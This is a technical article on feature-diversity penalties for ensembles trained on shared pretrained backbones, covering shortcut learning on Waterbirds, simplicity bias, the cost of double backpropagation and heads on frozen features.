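# Feature-diversity penalties on large pretrained networks

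## Shortcuts, diversity penalties and pretrained backbones

A feature-diversity penalty is a term that researchers add to the training loss when they train several neural networks side by side on the same data. The term grows when the networks rely on the same features of the input, so training pushes them towards different ones. The aim is for at least one network to avoid a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The idea comes from work on small networks. Most image and text classifiers today start from a large network already trained on other data, and researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps for classifiers built this way.

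### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual illustration of a shortcut is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training set about 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and about 95% of the landbirds have a forest. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the exact counts:

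| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right and the other 240 wrong. The bird is the core feature, meaning the one that defines the task. The background is a spurious feature, since it predicts the label only because of how Sagawa and colleagues assembled the training set.

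In the test set they broke the link by putting each kind of bird on land and on water equally often. Data like this, drawn from a different distribution than the training data, is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, gave Sagawa and colleagues a network with 97.3% average accuracy (weighting the four groups as in the training set) and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

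A shortcut can be remedied directly if it is known. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and with early stopping this brought worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. But the method needs a background label for every training image and some images in which bird and background don't match, while diversity penalties are meant for cases where neither is available.

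If the 240 exceptions were missing, bird and background would predict the label equally well, and the training set would not show which of them the labels were about. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a bird's shape and a blue sky both predict the label "bird" and the data contain no reason to prefer the shape. The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models can behave very differently on other data.

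Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image network on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions at all. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, which is worse than a coin toss. The same network reached 73.8% with the usual 95% correlation and 91.9% when backgrounds were balanced. (The 73.8% and the earlier 60.0% come from the same architecture on near-identical data, so the training recipe alone can move this number by more than ten points.)

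### Simplicity bias

When the data don't determine which predictive feature a neural network uses, gradient training often leads it to use the simplest one and ignore the others. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The simplest features need only one straight piece.

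Shah and colleagues' best-known test uses composite pictures, usually called MNIST-CIFAR images, in which a handwritten digit from MNIST sits above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half is enough to classify the picture, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The researchers trained four well-known architectures on the full pictures and then scrambled one half at a time. Scrambling the photographs left the outputs essentially unchanged, while scrambling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, which showed that all four had learned only the digit.

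A network can rely on a simple feature even when better ones are available. In a synthetic version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and added complex features that each gave 100%. The networks still used the noisy feature and reached only about 95% accuracy.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove something similar for a small case, a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is informative alone, while the third entry agrees with the label most of the time. The network's reliance on the third entry grows exponentially fast. Once the network uses it to classify most examples with confidence, the loss on them is nearly flat, and little gradient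 remains for learning the real rule. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy tends to 0% on them and 100% on the rest, even with roughly enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires these exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the inputs grow longer. When they stay at a fixed proportion, as in standard Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

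The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes digit images with an added spurious pixel. The bias helps while the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the dominant feature, but hurts once the pixel is bright. The amount of training data also changes which feature a network relies on, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026).

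### Why different random seeds often give the same shortcut

The simplest way to get several different models is to train the same network several times from different random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the data. When the data has one very easy feature, the resulting models differ little. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings of simple objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so that any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on drawings where the cues conflicted. Across ten random initialisations and three quite different architectures, the networks relied on colour, and two of the architectures scored at chance on every other cue.

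Their explanation is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that use a simple cue take up far more of the weight space than those that use a complex one. The random seed sets the starting point, and from almost any starting point the nearest good solution is a colour detector. Combining models trained from different seeds doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. Shah and colleagues found that, on their own datasets, ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature.

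A large body of evidence from practical systems counts against this. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The retrained models performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe them, and some had learned different shortcuts.

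both of these can be right, a reader may object at this point, but they can. Scimeca and Shah built datasets in which one cue is far easier than the rest. Natural data often offer several cues of similar difficulty, and there a seed has more room to tip the balance. Even so, a seed gives no control over which cue a model ends up with.

### Penalising aligned input gradients

A diversity penalty is meant to provide that control. It needs a measure of whether two models use the same feature. Comparing their predictions on the training set is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on nearly all training examples whatever features they use. Penalizing that agreement can only push one of them into errors.

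Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, compare input gradients instead. A model's input gradient is the derivative of its output with respect to its input. It has one number per input value, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that value. Two models can give the same answer on an image but have quite different gradients there.

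Take two models $f$ and $g$, and nudge an input $x$ a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $g$ fastest, which is the direction of its gradient. If $f$ relies on something else, its output should stay put. To first order, the change in $f$ is

$$f(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

Ross and colleagues divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which turns it into the cosine of the angle between them, then square it and average over the data:

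$$D(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right)^2\right].$$

A value of 0 means that the gradients are perpendicular at every input, so the small change that most affects one model has no effect on the other. A value of 1 means that the gradients always lie along the same line, so both models are most sensitive to the same change. Squaring makes opposite gradients count as alike, which is sensible because a model that reverses how it uses the background still relies on it.

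Suppose a picture is described by two numbers, $s$ for the bird's shape and $b$ for the background. The models $3b$ and $5b$ have gradients $(0,3)$ and $(0,5)$, and the penalty between them is 1. The penalty between $3b$ and $2s$ is 0. The model $s+b$, which uses both numbers equally, has a penalty of one half against any model that uses only one.

The training loss is the sum of the members' prediction losses plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the penalties over all pairs of members, where $\lambda$ sets how much diversity matters relative to accuracy. The procedure does not require anyone to specify the shortcut.

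Ross and colleagues tested this on tabular data, using networks with a single hidden layer of 256 units. Across five benchmark datasets, networks that differed only in their random seed had an average squared cosine between about 0.8 and 1. The penalty reduced it to about 0 in nearly every case. To imitate a shift in the data, they trained on the half of each dataset nearest the centre and tested on the rest. The penalty raised the AUC (a score for ranking cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, and made little or no difference on the other three. In predicting deaths in intensive care, it raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training cases but didn't help with over a million. That fits the idea behind the penalty, since more data usually leave fewer different ways to predict correctly.

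Images are harder because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every direction in that space leads to visual static rather than another plausible picture. Two networks can therefore have perpendicular gradients that differ only in their response to static, while both still rely on the background. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest, among other remedies, first learning a compact representation of the data and then applying the penalty to that representation.

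### Backbones, heads and fine-tuning

Large pretrained networks provide such a representation. The backbone is the large pretrained part, which turns an input into a vector of features. For ResNet-50, a common image network, that vector has 2,048 entries. The head is a small classifier, either linear or a shallow network, that turns the features into a prediction. On Waterbirds, a linear head needs only one weight per feature and a constant.

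The lightest way to adapt such a network to a new task is to freeze the backbone's weights and train only a head on its outputs, which are then called frozen features. A linear head trained this way is called a linear probe, and it also serves as a diagnostic. If a probe can distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on any background, the features must encode the type of bird in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

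Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, continues training every weight, including those in the backbone. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter falls between the two. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank-8 adapter, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

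People also combine these steps. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes fine-tuning either a pretrained ResNet-50 or a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images, then fitting linear probes to the fine-tuned network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses Waterbirds to probe and fine-tune CLIP and SigLIP2, two backbones trained on images paired with text. Pretraining alone does not eliminate shortcuts. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy at the start of this section was a pretrained ResNet-50 that had been fine-tuned.

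The choice of method determines where a diversity penalty can make ensemble members differ. Heads on frozen features all receive the same feature vector, so they can differ only in how they weigh those features. The natural quantity to compare is therefore the feature gradient, the derivative of a head's output with respect to the features instead of the raw pixels. Members with their own adapters or fine-tuned copies of the backbone can also change the features, though they all start from the same ones. Ross and colleagues devised their penalty for small networks that were trained from scratch and shared only their data, which leaves the question of how it behaves when every member is built on the same large pretrained network.

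## Why the penalty is expensive in a large network

Training adjusts a network's weights by differentiating the loss with respect to them. An input-gradient penalty puts a derivative inside the loss, so each training step has to differentiate a derivative. The technique for this, double backpropagation, is much older than diversity penalties. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, introduced it for a single network. Their aim was that small changes in the input should not change the output, and they added a term to the usual loss that depends on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In the modern notation of *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the objective is

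$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $H$ is the prediction loss. A diversity penalty compares the gradients of two networks instead of shrinking the gradient of one, but the calculation is the same kind.

### Double backpropagation step by step

Take a member $f$ with weights $\theta$ and a second member $g$. One training step on an input $x$ goes as follows.

1. The program runs $f$ forward on $x$ and stores the intermediate values of every layer.
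2. It backpropagates from the output to the input, which gives $\nabla_x f$. Ordinary training keeps no record of how a gradient came about. Here the program has to keep one, because the gradient is about to enter the loss. (In PyTorch, the option is `create_graph=True`.)
3. It does the same for $g$ and computes the penalty from the two gradients.
4. It backpropagates from the penalty to the weights, passing first through the record of the gradient calculation and then through the forward pass.

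To see what the last step computes, take the squared dot product as the penalty, $D=(\nabla_x f\cdot\nabla_x g)^2$. Ross and colleagues also divide by the gradients' lengths, which makes the algebra longer but doesn't change the argument. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}=2\,(\nabla_x f\cdot\nabla_x g)\;\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\nabla_x g.$$

The mixed second derivative in the middle is a matrix with one row per weight and one column per input value. For a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and 150,528 input values, the matrix would have nearly 4 trillion entries and take up about 15 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

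The program needs only the product of the matrix and the vector $\nabla_x g$, not the matrix itself. If $v$ is that vector, held constant, then $\nabla_x f\cdot v$ is a single number, and one backpropagation pass computes its gradient with respect to all the weights. That gradient is exactly the matrix times $v$. Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* derives such products for a family of Jacobian penalties that includes Drucker and Le Cun's, and shows that computing the exact weight gradient takes only a constant multiple of the time of an ordinary gradient.

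### A worked example

Let $f_1(x)=(w\cdot x)^2/2$ with weights $w=(1,1)$, let $f_2(x)=x_1$ with no weights to train, and take the input $x=(1,0)$.

The input gradient of $f_1$ is $(w\cdot x)\,w=(1,1)$, so $f_1$ is equally sensitive to both inputs. The gradient of $f_2$ is $(1,0)$. To differentiate the penalty, we keep the weights as variables. At this input $w\cdot x=w_1$, so the gradient of $f_1$ is $(w_1^2,\,w_1w_2)$. Its dot product with $(1,0)$ is $w_1^2$, and the penalty is the square of that, $w_1^4=1$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights is $(4w_1^3,0)=(4,0)$.

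The general formula gives the same answer:

$$2\cdot 1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A program would skip the matrix and differentiate the number $w_1^2$ directly, which gives $(2,0)$, then double it.

A gradient step of size 0.1 reduces $w_1$ from 1 to 0.6 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The penalty drops to $0.6^4$, or about 0.13, and the input gradient of $f_1$ becomes $(0.36,\,0.6)$. So $f_1$ now relies less on $x_1$, both absolutely and relative to $x_2$.

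Both entries shrank, though, and an unnormalised penalty can fall simply because a model becomes less sensitive to everything. Only the prediction loss counteracts this. The squared cosine, which ignores overall size, also fell from 0.5 to about 0.26, so the gradient's direction changed too.

### Time and memory per training step

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the procedure as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass to the backward pass. In most networks, the operations that take the most compute are the large multiplications or convolutions that carry values forward through a layer or gradients back through it. For a network with $L$ layers, Etmann counts $2L-1$ of these in ordinary training and $5L-2$ with a general gradient penalty, leaving out the products that form the weight gradients. With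 50 layers, that is 99 against 248, or about two and a half times as many. Drucker and Le Cun's original penalty needs only $4L-1$, because ordinary training already computes the gradient it penalises. A diversity penalty on the members' output scores can't reuse values in this way.

The penalty takes less computation in some networks. A ReLU unit, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, has two linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. If every activation is of this kind and the penalty uses the raw output scores before the softmax, the penalty's derivative doesn't have to be propagated back through the forward pass. The total computation then falls to $4L-1$, about twice the ordinary amount. Transformers don't get this reduction because attention contains a softmax in every layer and the usual activations are smooth curves.

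Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, its input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the penalty also jumps as the weights change. On a toy problem, Etmann found that averaging over a batch of examples smooths out most of these jumps.

Memory use grows for the same reason as computing time. The program has to store the intermediate values of the input-gradient calculation as well as those of the forward pass, which roughly doubles the memory needed for each example.

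Few measurements of the overhead are available, and they are for penalties on the size of a single network's gradient. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) differentiates twice but uses random projections to reduce the work. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses finite differences to avoid differentiating twice.

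| Source | Network and data | Method | Training time relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST | Random projection | About 1.3 times |
| Hoffman and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random projection | About 2 times |
| Finlay and Oberman | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Finite differences | About 2.5 times |
| Finlay and Oberman | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Finite differences | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

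The doubling for ResNet-18 agrees with Etmann's count for ReLU networks. LeNet is so small that its factor of 1.3 is probably a poor guide to large models. The ImageNet runs went from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9 hours on four consumer graphics cards. None of these networks is a transformer, and none of the runs compared two networks, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide to how much the penalty adds for each member.

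Roughly doubling the computation is manageable for one network, and people accept larger increases for other kinds of robust training. The larger problem is the number of members. If every member is a complete network, $K$ members need $K$ copies of the backbone, $K$ forward passes and $K$ rounds of double backpropagation. For 64 copies of ResNet-50, the weights, gradients and Adam optimiser's running averages take up about 26 gigabytes, excluding anything stored for the images. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the same components take up about 112 gigabytes for a single copy.

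The number of comparisons looks worse than it is. Sixty-four members form $64\cdot 63/2=2{,}016$ pairs, but comparing a pair takes only a dot product of two lists of 150,528 numbers. All 2,016 dot products take about 0.3 billion multiplications per image, while a single forward pass of ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion. Nor does each pair need its own round of double backpropagation. For the squared dot product, the penalty's derivative with respect to member $i$'s input gradient is a single vector,

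$$u_i=\sum_{j\neq i}2\,(\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j)\,\nabla f_j,$$

and multiplying member $i$'s mixed-derivative matrix by $u_i$ deals with all 63 of its partners together. The main cost therefore grows in proportion to $K$ and not to its square.

The comparisons create a memory problem because the simplest program keeps the records of all $K$ members until it has compared every gradient. A program can save memory by computing the gradients first, storing only those, and then returning to the members one by one, but it has to compute each input gradient twice.

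### Attention kernels and checkpointing

In a transformer, the attention software can prevent double backpropagation from running. An attention layer scores every token against every other, so each attention head produces an $N\times N$ table for a sequence of $N$ tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used family of GPU programs (kernels) for this step, never stores the whole table. It computes the table in small tiles in the chip's fast memory, keeps a summary number for each row, and recomputes the tiles for the backward pass.

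The savings depend on hand-written kernels for the output and its first derivative. Automatic differentiation can't trace the operations inside them, so someone has to write the second derivative by hand too. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) points out that FlashAttention doesn't include this second-derivative operation, which the paper calls "backward-over-backward".

The usual fallback is to build attention from ordinary tensor operations, which a program can differentiate any number of times, but the full attention tables must then be stored in memory again. Givans and colleagues tried this on one attention layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with a batch of four sequences on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPU ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. This is plausible because, with 12 heads and four sequences, one set of tables at that length has 3.2 billion entries.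 Each set takes up more than 6 gigabytes even in 16-bit numbers, and the second derivative needs several sets.

Custom kernels have begun to fill the gap. FlashBoB, which Givans and colleagues published in September 2026, reached 262,144 tokens. One earlier set of kernels reached 8,192 on the same hardware but failed at 16,384. FlashBoB computes the exact second derivative in two passes over the tiles, one by rows and one by columns, and stores only two new numbers per row between them. In complete training steps on ten language models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory. Those tests used second-derivative optimisers rather than diversity training, but an input-gradient penalty needs the same operation from an attention layer, so the kernel should work for that too.

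The effect of the fallback depends on the length of the input. A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches, so the tables are tiny and the fallback does little more than slow the computation somewhat. On long texts, the fallback can make the penalty impossible to use.

Activation checkpointing, another common way to save memory, works poorly with double backpropagation. It discards most of the intermediate values of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. PyTorch's older, "reentrant" version doesn't work with `torch.autograd.grad`, the function people normally use to obtain input gradients, but the newer version does. Even the newer version saves less memory here than usual, because the penalty also needs the intermediate values of the input-gradient calculation, which the program generally keeps in full.

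### Text inputs

Language models pose a difficulty because their output has no derivative with respect to the input tokens. Each token is an index into a vocabulary, and an index, unlike the pixel values in an image, can't change by a small amount.

The model's first layer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and every later step is continuous. The embeddings are therefore the earliest point at which a gradient exists, so an "input gradient" for text means a gradient with respect to them. For 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, this gradient has 393,216 entries, more than for a colour photograph of the usual size.

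A diversity penalty can meaningfully compare two members' gradients only if both members use the same embedding table. If each member had its own trainable table, training could rotate one member's embeddings and undo the rotation in the next layer. The gradients would then differ even though that member still processed the text exactly as before. Freezing the shared table prevents this.

The other consequence is that a small step away from one word's embedding almost never lands on another word. Two members might therefore differ only at points between embeddings, which no real text produces, much as two image models might differ only in how they respond to visual static.

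### Cheaper substitutes

Finite differences replace the derivative with two evaluations of the network. The idea isn't new: *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) credits Ororbia and colleagues with a version that penalised the change in loss between a data point and a nearby adversarial one. Finlay and Oberman first compute the input gradient of the loss $\ell$ by ordinary backpropagation and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction $d$. They then treat $d$ as a constant and penalise

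$$\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2\approx\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

with a step of $h=0.01$ in their experiments. Only ordinary first derivatives occur, so two regular rounds of backpropagation are enough. Compared with double backpropagation, they saw a speed improvement of roughly 10% on networks sized for MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks.

The same substitution works between two models if the direction comes from the other model's gradient. The program then actually makes the small nudge along $g$'s gradient that was used to derive the penalty. Instead of making a separate nudge for every pair, it can nudge each member once along its combined vector $u_i$, suitably scaled. The method also suits transformers because it needs only the first derivative that FlashAttention already provides.

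The difference quotient loses accuracy if the network curves along the step. In the worked example, nudging $f_1$ by $h$ along $(1,0)$ gives $1+h/2$ where the true value is 1, an error of half a percent at $h=0.01$. A smaller step reduces this error but increases the error from rounding. Even at $h=0.01$, storing the outputs 0.5 and 0.51005 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, changes their difference from 0.01005 to 0.0117, and the estimate becomes 1.17. Finlay and Oberman regard the curvature error as partly useful, since penalising it also makes the loss less curved, which helps against adversarial attacks. That benefit has no obvious counterpart when the aim is to make two models different.

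Random projections address another expense. A classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ output scores, each with its own input gradient, and a penalty on the whole Jacobian $J$ needs $C$ rounds of backpropagation. For the thousand classes of ImageNet that's out of the question. Hoffman and colleagues draw a random vector $\hat v$ of length 1, mix the scores into one number with it, and differentiate only that. On average this gives the right answer:

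$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat v}\left[\lVert\hat v\cdot J\rVert^2\right],$$

where the left side is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. A single estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 times the true value, but the noise largely cancels over a batch. With batches of 100 and one projection each, models trained with the estimate were nearly identical to models trained with the exact penalty.

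The gain is smaller for diversity training, because the method still differentiates twice and removes only the factor of $C$. Teney and colleagues remove that factor more simply, by using only the gradient of each member's highest score. Projections would help in comparing the full Jacobians of two members, and the estimated dot product would be right on average. The square of that estimate would be too large on average, because squaring adds the variance of the noise, so the members would look more alike than they are.

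Forward-mode differentiation avoids differentiating through a backward pass. It propagates a chosen direction $v$ through the network alongside the input and computes $\nabla_x f\cdot v$, the rate at which $f$ changes along $v$. Ordinary backpropagation from that number to the weights then gives the mixed-derivative product. If $v$ is the vector $u_i$ from above, computed beforehand and held constant, the result is the exact gradient of the penalty.

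Flake and Pearlmutter's algorithm uses a forward-mode sweep of this kind. They estimate that the additional forward and backward sweeps take nearly the same amount of computation as an ordinary pair. The algorithm also has to store a rate of change for each variable in the network. They demonstrated it on a network with ten hidden units. In a modern network, the obstacle is again software, because every operation, including the attention kernel, needs a forward-mode rule.

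A program could avoid computing the members' gradients by choosing $v$ at random and multiplying the two members' responses to it. Averaged over many random directions, this product approaches the dot product of the gradients. But if the gradients have length 1, the dot product lies between −1 and 1, and an estimate from a single Gaussian direction has a standard deviation of at least 1. Reducing that to 0.1 takes at least a hundred directions for each image, which requires more computation than double backpropagation.

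With all these substitutes, every member still has to run its own full network forward and backward at least once, which is the largest part of the computation. Teney and colleagues say that extending their method to complete ResNets involves "no conceptual leap" and that they hadn't tried it for lack of computing resources. In their experiments with a pretrained ResNet, the members share that network and differ only in small heads with two hidden layers. They say computational reasons dictated this division, which let them train 96 heads at once on a laptop's graphics card.

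## The case for penalising only the heads on frozen features

Teney and colleagues base their case for the penalty on underspecification. When several features are equally predictive, the training data can't show which one matters, so that information has to come from somewhere else. Many methods for OOD data use it during training, for example as a label for the visual style of every image. Teney and colleagues instead train many classifiers that fit the data in different ways, and only then use outside information, such as a small OOD validation set, to pick one. Their argument doesn't depend on where the backbone ends and the heads begin, a boundary they call "somewhat arbitrary".

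Simplicity bias is a reason to expect useful variety among the heads. Ordinary training returns roughly the simplest predictor that fits the data, so a set of classifiers that differ from it must include more complex ones. This doesn't show that the more complex classifiers are better. With frozen features, the argument also requires that the backbone has kept the complex feature in some usable form.

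### The training objective

Let $f$ be the shared backbone, $h=f(x)$ the feature vector it computes for an image $x$, and $g_1,\dots,g_n$ the heads. Teney and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i\circ f)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla_h g_i^\star(h^k)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h^k).$$

The first sum contains each head's ordinary classification loss. The second adds up the dot products of the two heads' feature gradients for every pair of heads and every training image $k$.

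The star means that the penalty uses only the gradient of a head's highest score, the score for the class it currently predicts. Teney and colleagues also tried the gradients of the correct class's score and of the loss, and both worked less well.

They justify the penalty with a first-order approximation. Near a training image with features $h^{\mathrm{tr}}$,

$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h^{\mathrm{tr}})+(h-h^{\mathrm{tr}})\cdot\nabla_h g_i^\star(h^{\mathrm{tr}}).$$

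The classification losses push the first term towards the same value for all heads. The penalty makes the second term differ between heads, so their predictions diverge as a test image moves away from the training data. This holds only close to a training image, and only if the test images move in a direction along which the heads' gradients differ, which the formula does not guarantee.

Teney and colleagues use the plain dot product of the heads' gradients, without squaring it or dividing it by the gradients' lengths as Ross and colleagues do. Heads can therefore lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge, and can even make it negative. Suppose shape $s$ and background $b$ both equal 1 for every waterbird in the training set and −1 for every landbird. The gradients of the heads $s$ and $b$ have a dot product of 0. The heads $2s-b$ and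 $2b-s$ classify the training set just as well, but the dot product of their gradients is −4. For a waterbird on land, where $s=1$ and $b=-1$, they output 3 and −3. The penalty thus rewards each head for using the other head's feature in reverse, and only the strength $\lambda$ and the length of training limit how far this goes. Still, in Teney and colleagues' experiments, the plain dot product did at least as well as cosines and several more elaborate measures.

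The penalty for heads on ResNet features is slightly modified. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature before taking the dot product, so a feature that is zero for a given image doesn't count for that image. This worked clearly better than using the gradient alone.

### What the penalty measures in feature space

A linear head computes $g(h)=w\cdot h+b$. Its feature gradient is $w$ for every image, so the penalty between two heads is $w_i\cdot w_j$ times the number of images. The derivative of this penalty with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $w_j$, so training needs no second derivatives. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) rely on this simplification in *Predicting is not Understanding*, a follow-up to the original method. The simplification still holds when the gradients are multiplied by feature values, which only gives more weight to features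 that are often large.

When the head has hidden layers, the gradient changes from image to image and training has to differentiate twice, but only through the head. The heads that Teney and colleagues put on a ResNet-50 have two hidden layers of 512 units and six outputs, or about 1.3 million weights each. Running 64 of them on an image takes about 84 million multiplications, roughly 2% of the backbone's 4 billion. Because the backbone is frozen, a program can also run it once per image, store the 2,048 features and never backpropagate through it.

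The saving changes what the penalty measures. By the chain rule, the gradient of a linear head with respect to the pixels is $J^\top w$, where $J$ is the backbone's Jacobian at that image, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. The dot product of two heads' input gradients is therefore

$$(J^\top w_1)\cdot(J^\top w_2)=w_1^\top JJ^\top w_2.$$

The feature-space penalty leaves out the $JJ^\top$ factor in the inner product of the input gradients. Perpendicular heads are guaranteed to have perpendicular input gradients only if $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity, and there is no reason to expect that of a trained backbone.

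Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the background $x_1$ and the shape $x_2$, and the backbone computes the features $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2$. Then

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If one head has weights $(1,0)$ and another has weights $(0,1)$, the cosine between their feature gradients is 0. Their input gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The penalty treats the heads as unrelated even though they respond equally strongly to the background.

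The head that responds only to shape is $h_2-h_1$, with weights $(-1,1)$ and input gradient $(0,1)$. Its weights have a cosine of −0.71 with those of the background head, so a squared penalty would push training away from the head that avoids the shortcut. A penalty on the plain dot product happens to favour the shape head here, but it would penalise that head if the backbone computed $h_2=x_2-x_1$ instead, because the head's weights would then be $(1,1)$. In a deep backbone, $J$ also varies between images, so the same two heads can have perpendicular input gradients on one image and nearly parallel ones on another.

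Comparing heads in feature space still has an advantage over comparing them in pixel space. A good backbone filters out most visual noise, so directions in feature space are more likely to be meaningful. But the comparison then depends on how the backbone happens to mix its features and how often it repeats them.

Repeated features are a practical concern. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ both measure the background and are always equal, the heads $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular but make identical predictions. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Of its 32 final features, 26 closely tracked the colour and four tracked the shape. On such a backbone, 26 heads could have perpendicular weights and all rely on colour.

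The same problem rules out training a shared backbone with the penalty. The original objective allows this in principle, although Teney and colleagues kept their ResNets frozen while they trained the heads. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that the backbone could copy one feature into several channels and give each head its own copy. This would lower the penalty without increasing diversity.

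### Collages without a pretrained backbone

The largest improvement in the original paper comes from an experiment with no backbone. Teney and colleagues extended the MNIST-CIFAR pictures of Shah and colleagues to collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house-number digit (SVHN), a piece of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a vehicle (CIFAR-10). Each block shows one of two classes, and in the training set all four agree with the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one block informative and randomises the other three, so you can tell which block a model relies on by comparing its accuracy across the sets.

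Each model is a separate network with two hidden layers of 16 units and about 4,400 weights. It takes in the collage as 256 grey values, and the penalty compares gradients with respect to those values. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model in the set on each test set, averaged over five runs.

| Models trained | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
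| 32 with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
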